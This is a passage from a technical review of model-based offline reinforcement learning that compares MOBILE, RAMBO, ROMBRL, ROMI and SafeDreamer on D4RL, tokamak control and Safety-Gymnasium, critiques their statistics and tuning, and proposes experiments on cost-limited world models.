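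DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 have replaced MBPO and REDQ as the standard baselines. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced the same year, did so for 104 control tasks. DreamerV3 trains its model to account for recorded observations and rewards. TD-MPC2 trains its latent model to predict the next representation, the reward and the value of actions, without reconstructing observations. A new joint method would therefore have to improve on a baseline that already uses a value signal to train its model, though without a bound on return.

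### Results on fixed data

Most offline comparisons use D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated robot control and other tasks. D4RL scales returns so that a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The strongest likelihood-trained baseline is MOBILE (Sun et al., 2023), which trains an ensemble of models, then keeps them fixed and lowers its value estimates where they disagree.

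RAMBO instead updates the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the data. ROMBRL, by Chen and colleagues, also does this, with the policy as leader and the implicit term included in the policy's gradient. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, ROMI. It finds the lowest value in a small neighbourhood around each recorded next state and trains the model to predict states of about that value. A second network weights the recorded transitions so that likelihood training supports this goal while keeping the model close to the real dynamics.

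| Method | How the model learns | D4RL without noise | D4RL with noise | Tokamak control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Likelihood, weighted by the policy's visits | 68.5 (6 datasets) | – | – |
| MOBILE | Likelihood, then fixed | 95.9 (9) | 85.3 (9), 70.7 (12) | −155.5 |
| RAMBO | Likelihood with a small adversarial term | 82.7 (9) | 66.0 (9), 55.8 (12) | −167.6 |
| ROMBRL | Adversarial, policy leads | 92.8 (9) | 93.4 (9), 77.7 (12) | −47.1 |
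| ROMI | Weighted likelihood, cautious values | Well above RAMBO, level with or above MOBILE | – | – |

The score for Yang and colleagues is an average over six of the locomotion datasets in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*. The numbers for MOBILE, RAMBO and ROMBRL come from Chen and colleagues, who took the noiseless baseline scores from a public software library. Qiao and colleagues describe ROMI's results on NeoRL, a second offline benchmark, in the same terms.

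The likelihood-trained MOBILE scores three points higher than ROMBRL without noise. ROMBRL moves ahead when Chen and colleagues add random noise to each state change during testing, with a standard deviation of 5% of the change's size. MOBILE then loses 11% of its score, while ROMBRL loses nothing. A worst-case objective should have this effect, and Chen and colleagues describe the small deficit without noise as an expected tradeoff. The result is evidence that adversarial training makes a policy more robust when the environment changes, but it doesn't show that likelihood training produces a worse model of an unchanged environment.

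The size of the advantage is less certain. Nearly half of ROMBRL's lead over MOBILE on the nine noisy datasets comes from one dataset, which mixes medium and expert data for a hopping robot. MOBILE averaged 79.6 there with a standard deviation of 45.5 over three seeds, about what one failed run and two good ones would give. Chen and colleagues support their claims with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread between seeds, and treat values of 2 or more as statistically significant. But Cohen's d measures the size of an effect, not how likely it is to have arisen by chance, and three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread.

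Tuning may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues found that the size of ROMBRL's uncertainty set should match the strength of the disturbance. Designers can choose that size well if they know the test noise, but they have to guess when deploying a robot in an unfamiliar place. The two methods also differ in computation, because ROMBRL keeps retraining its model while MOBILE's stays fixed.

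In one ablation, Chen and colleagues changed only the update rule. On medium-quality data for a walking robot, alternating updates like RAMBO's gave the lowest return, and adding the implicit term helped only slightly. Return rose much more when the policy's gradient also accounted for changes in the multiplier that keeps the model inside its uncertainty set. This is good evidence that the form of the policy's gradient matters, but it comes from a single dataset.

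The tokamak tasks are to control the plasma in a fusion reactor so that its rotation, density and pressure follow recorded targets. Scores are negated tracking errors, so scores closer to zero are better. ROMBRL had the best average, but about three quarters of its lead over MOBILE came from the rotation task, where MOBILE's results varied enormously between seeds. EDAC, a model-free method, did better than ROMBRL on the pressure task. The "real" environment in these tests is an ensemble of models trained on data from DIII-D, a reactor in San Diego. The results therefore show how well a policy transfers from one learned model to another, which is a weaker test than running it on a reactor.

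RAMBO's scores need a different caveat because, as Qiao and colleagues point out, its published code gives the adversarial term a weight of only 0.0003. They tried weights from 0 to 0.1 on nine D4RL datasets. In the case they discuss in detail, a running animal with medium and expert data, weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 led to similar value estimates, so the adversarial term had very little effect at those weights. At 0.05 the estimates diverged to extreme negative values, and at 0.1 the model's gradients also exploded.

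With a weight of 0, RAMBO trains its model only by likelihood. If the published weight affects returns as little as it affected these value estimates, RAMBO's scores are mostly those of a likelihood-trained agent without MOBILE's penalty for disagreement. The gap between RAMBO and MOBILE then shows the benefit of that penalty and is weak evidence about adversarial training. Qiao and colleagues attribute the instability to the way RAMBO lowers values. Its gradient pushes the model towards regions where value drops sharply, and a fixed weight cannot limit this. How conservative ROMI is depends on the radius of the neighbourhood, which is easier to control.

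### Does training the model for return do harm?

Chen and colleagues warn against training a model for return on fixed data. They base this warning on results from two papers, the MOBILE paper and apparently the one by Yang and colleagues.

On the six datasets in the table, MOBILE averages 82.0 even with noise, while the method of Yang and colleagues averages 68.5 without it. But their model trains on weighted likelihood, not on return, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about a model that learns to make its policy look successful.

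The two papers also use different policy learners, penalties and software, and these differences can affect scores more than whether the model is fixed or trained jointly with the policy. COMBO, another method that keeps its model fixed, appears in both sets of experiments. On the same six kinds of data, it averaged 46.0 when Yang and colleagues ran it without noise, which should have been easier, and 68.5 when Chen and colleagues ran it with noise. That 22.5-point gap is larger than the 13.5 points between MOBILE and the method of Yang and colleagues. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments on those six, their method scored higher than both fixed-model methods they ran, COMBO and MOPO. MOPO averaged 52.5.

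The warning is still reasonable in theory, because fixed data can't correct an optimistic model like the one MEX would choose. It would be easy to test directly with RAMBO's code. A positive weight on RAMBO's adversarial term trains the model to lower the policy's value, a weight of zero gives likelihood training, and a negative weight would train the model to raise the value. Researchers could extend the tests of Qiao and colleagues to small negative weights, keeping the data, networks and policy learner the same. If real return fell as the weight became more negative, that would be direct evidence for the warning.

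### Current world models under a cost limit

Some likelihood-trained world models already handle costs. In 2023, Huang, Ji and colleagues introduced SafeDreamer, which adds cost predictions to a Dreamer model and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit cost, including while it plans. They tested it on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or move objects without touching hazards, and reported nearly zero cost on a range of tasks, some with only camera images as input. Shmueli and Shperberg's multi-agent method takes a similar approach.

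No published work appears to have tested a return-bounding joint objective on Safety-Gymnasium and reported real cost. The nearest recent work is *Optimistic World Models*, but it is designed for exploration rather than for staying within a cost budget. MnM-approx, ALM and ROMBRL have all been tested on simulated robots that can fall, but the comparisons reflect falls only through lower return, so they don't show whether joint training made the robots fall more or less often.

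A useful experiment would start from SafeDreamer and keep its encoder, cost predictor, planner and policy learner. One agent would train its latent model by likelihood as usual, a classifier-only agent would train it for realism, and a joint agent would add the value term. All three would get the same number of updates and the same tuning. The results should include real return, the real cost of the finished policy, total cost during training, and the cost each model predicted.

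The results of such an experiment could depend on the choice of task. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, touching a hazard adds cost but doesn't reduce the reward, and the quickest way to a goal may lead through a hazard. By the covariance formula, a tilted model would tend to overstate cost on these tasks, making the agent too cautious. It would understate cost on tasks where a fall ends the run, and the agent would become reckless. An agent trained on a joint objective could therefore stay within the cost budget on every navigation task but exceed it when controlling a robot that has to keep its balance, so the experiment needs both kinds of task.
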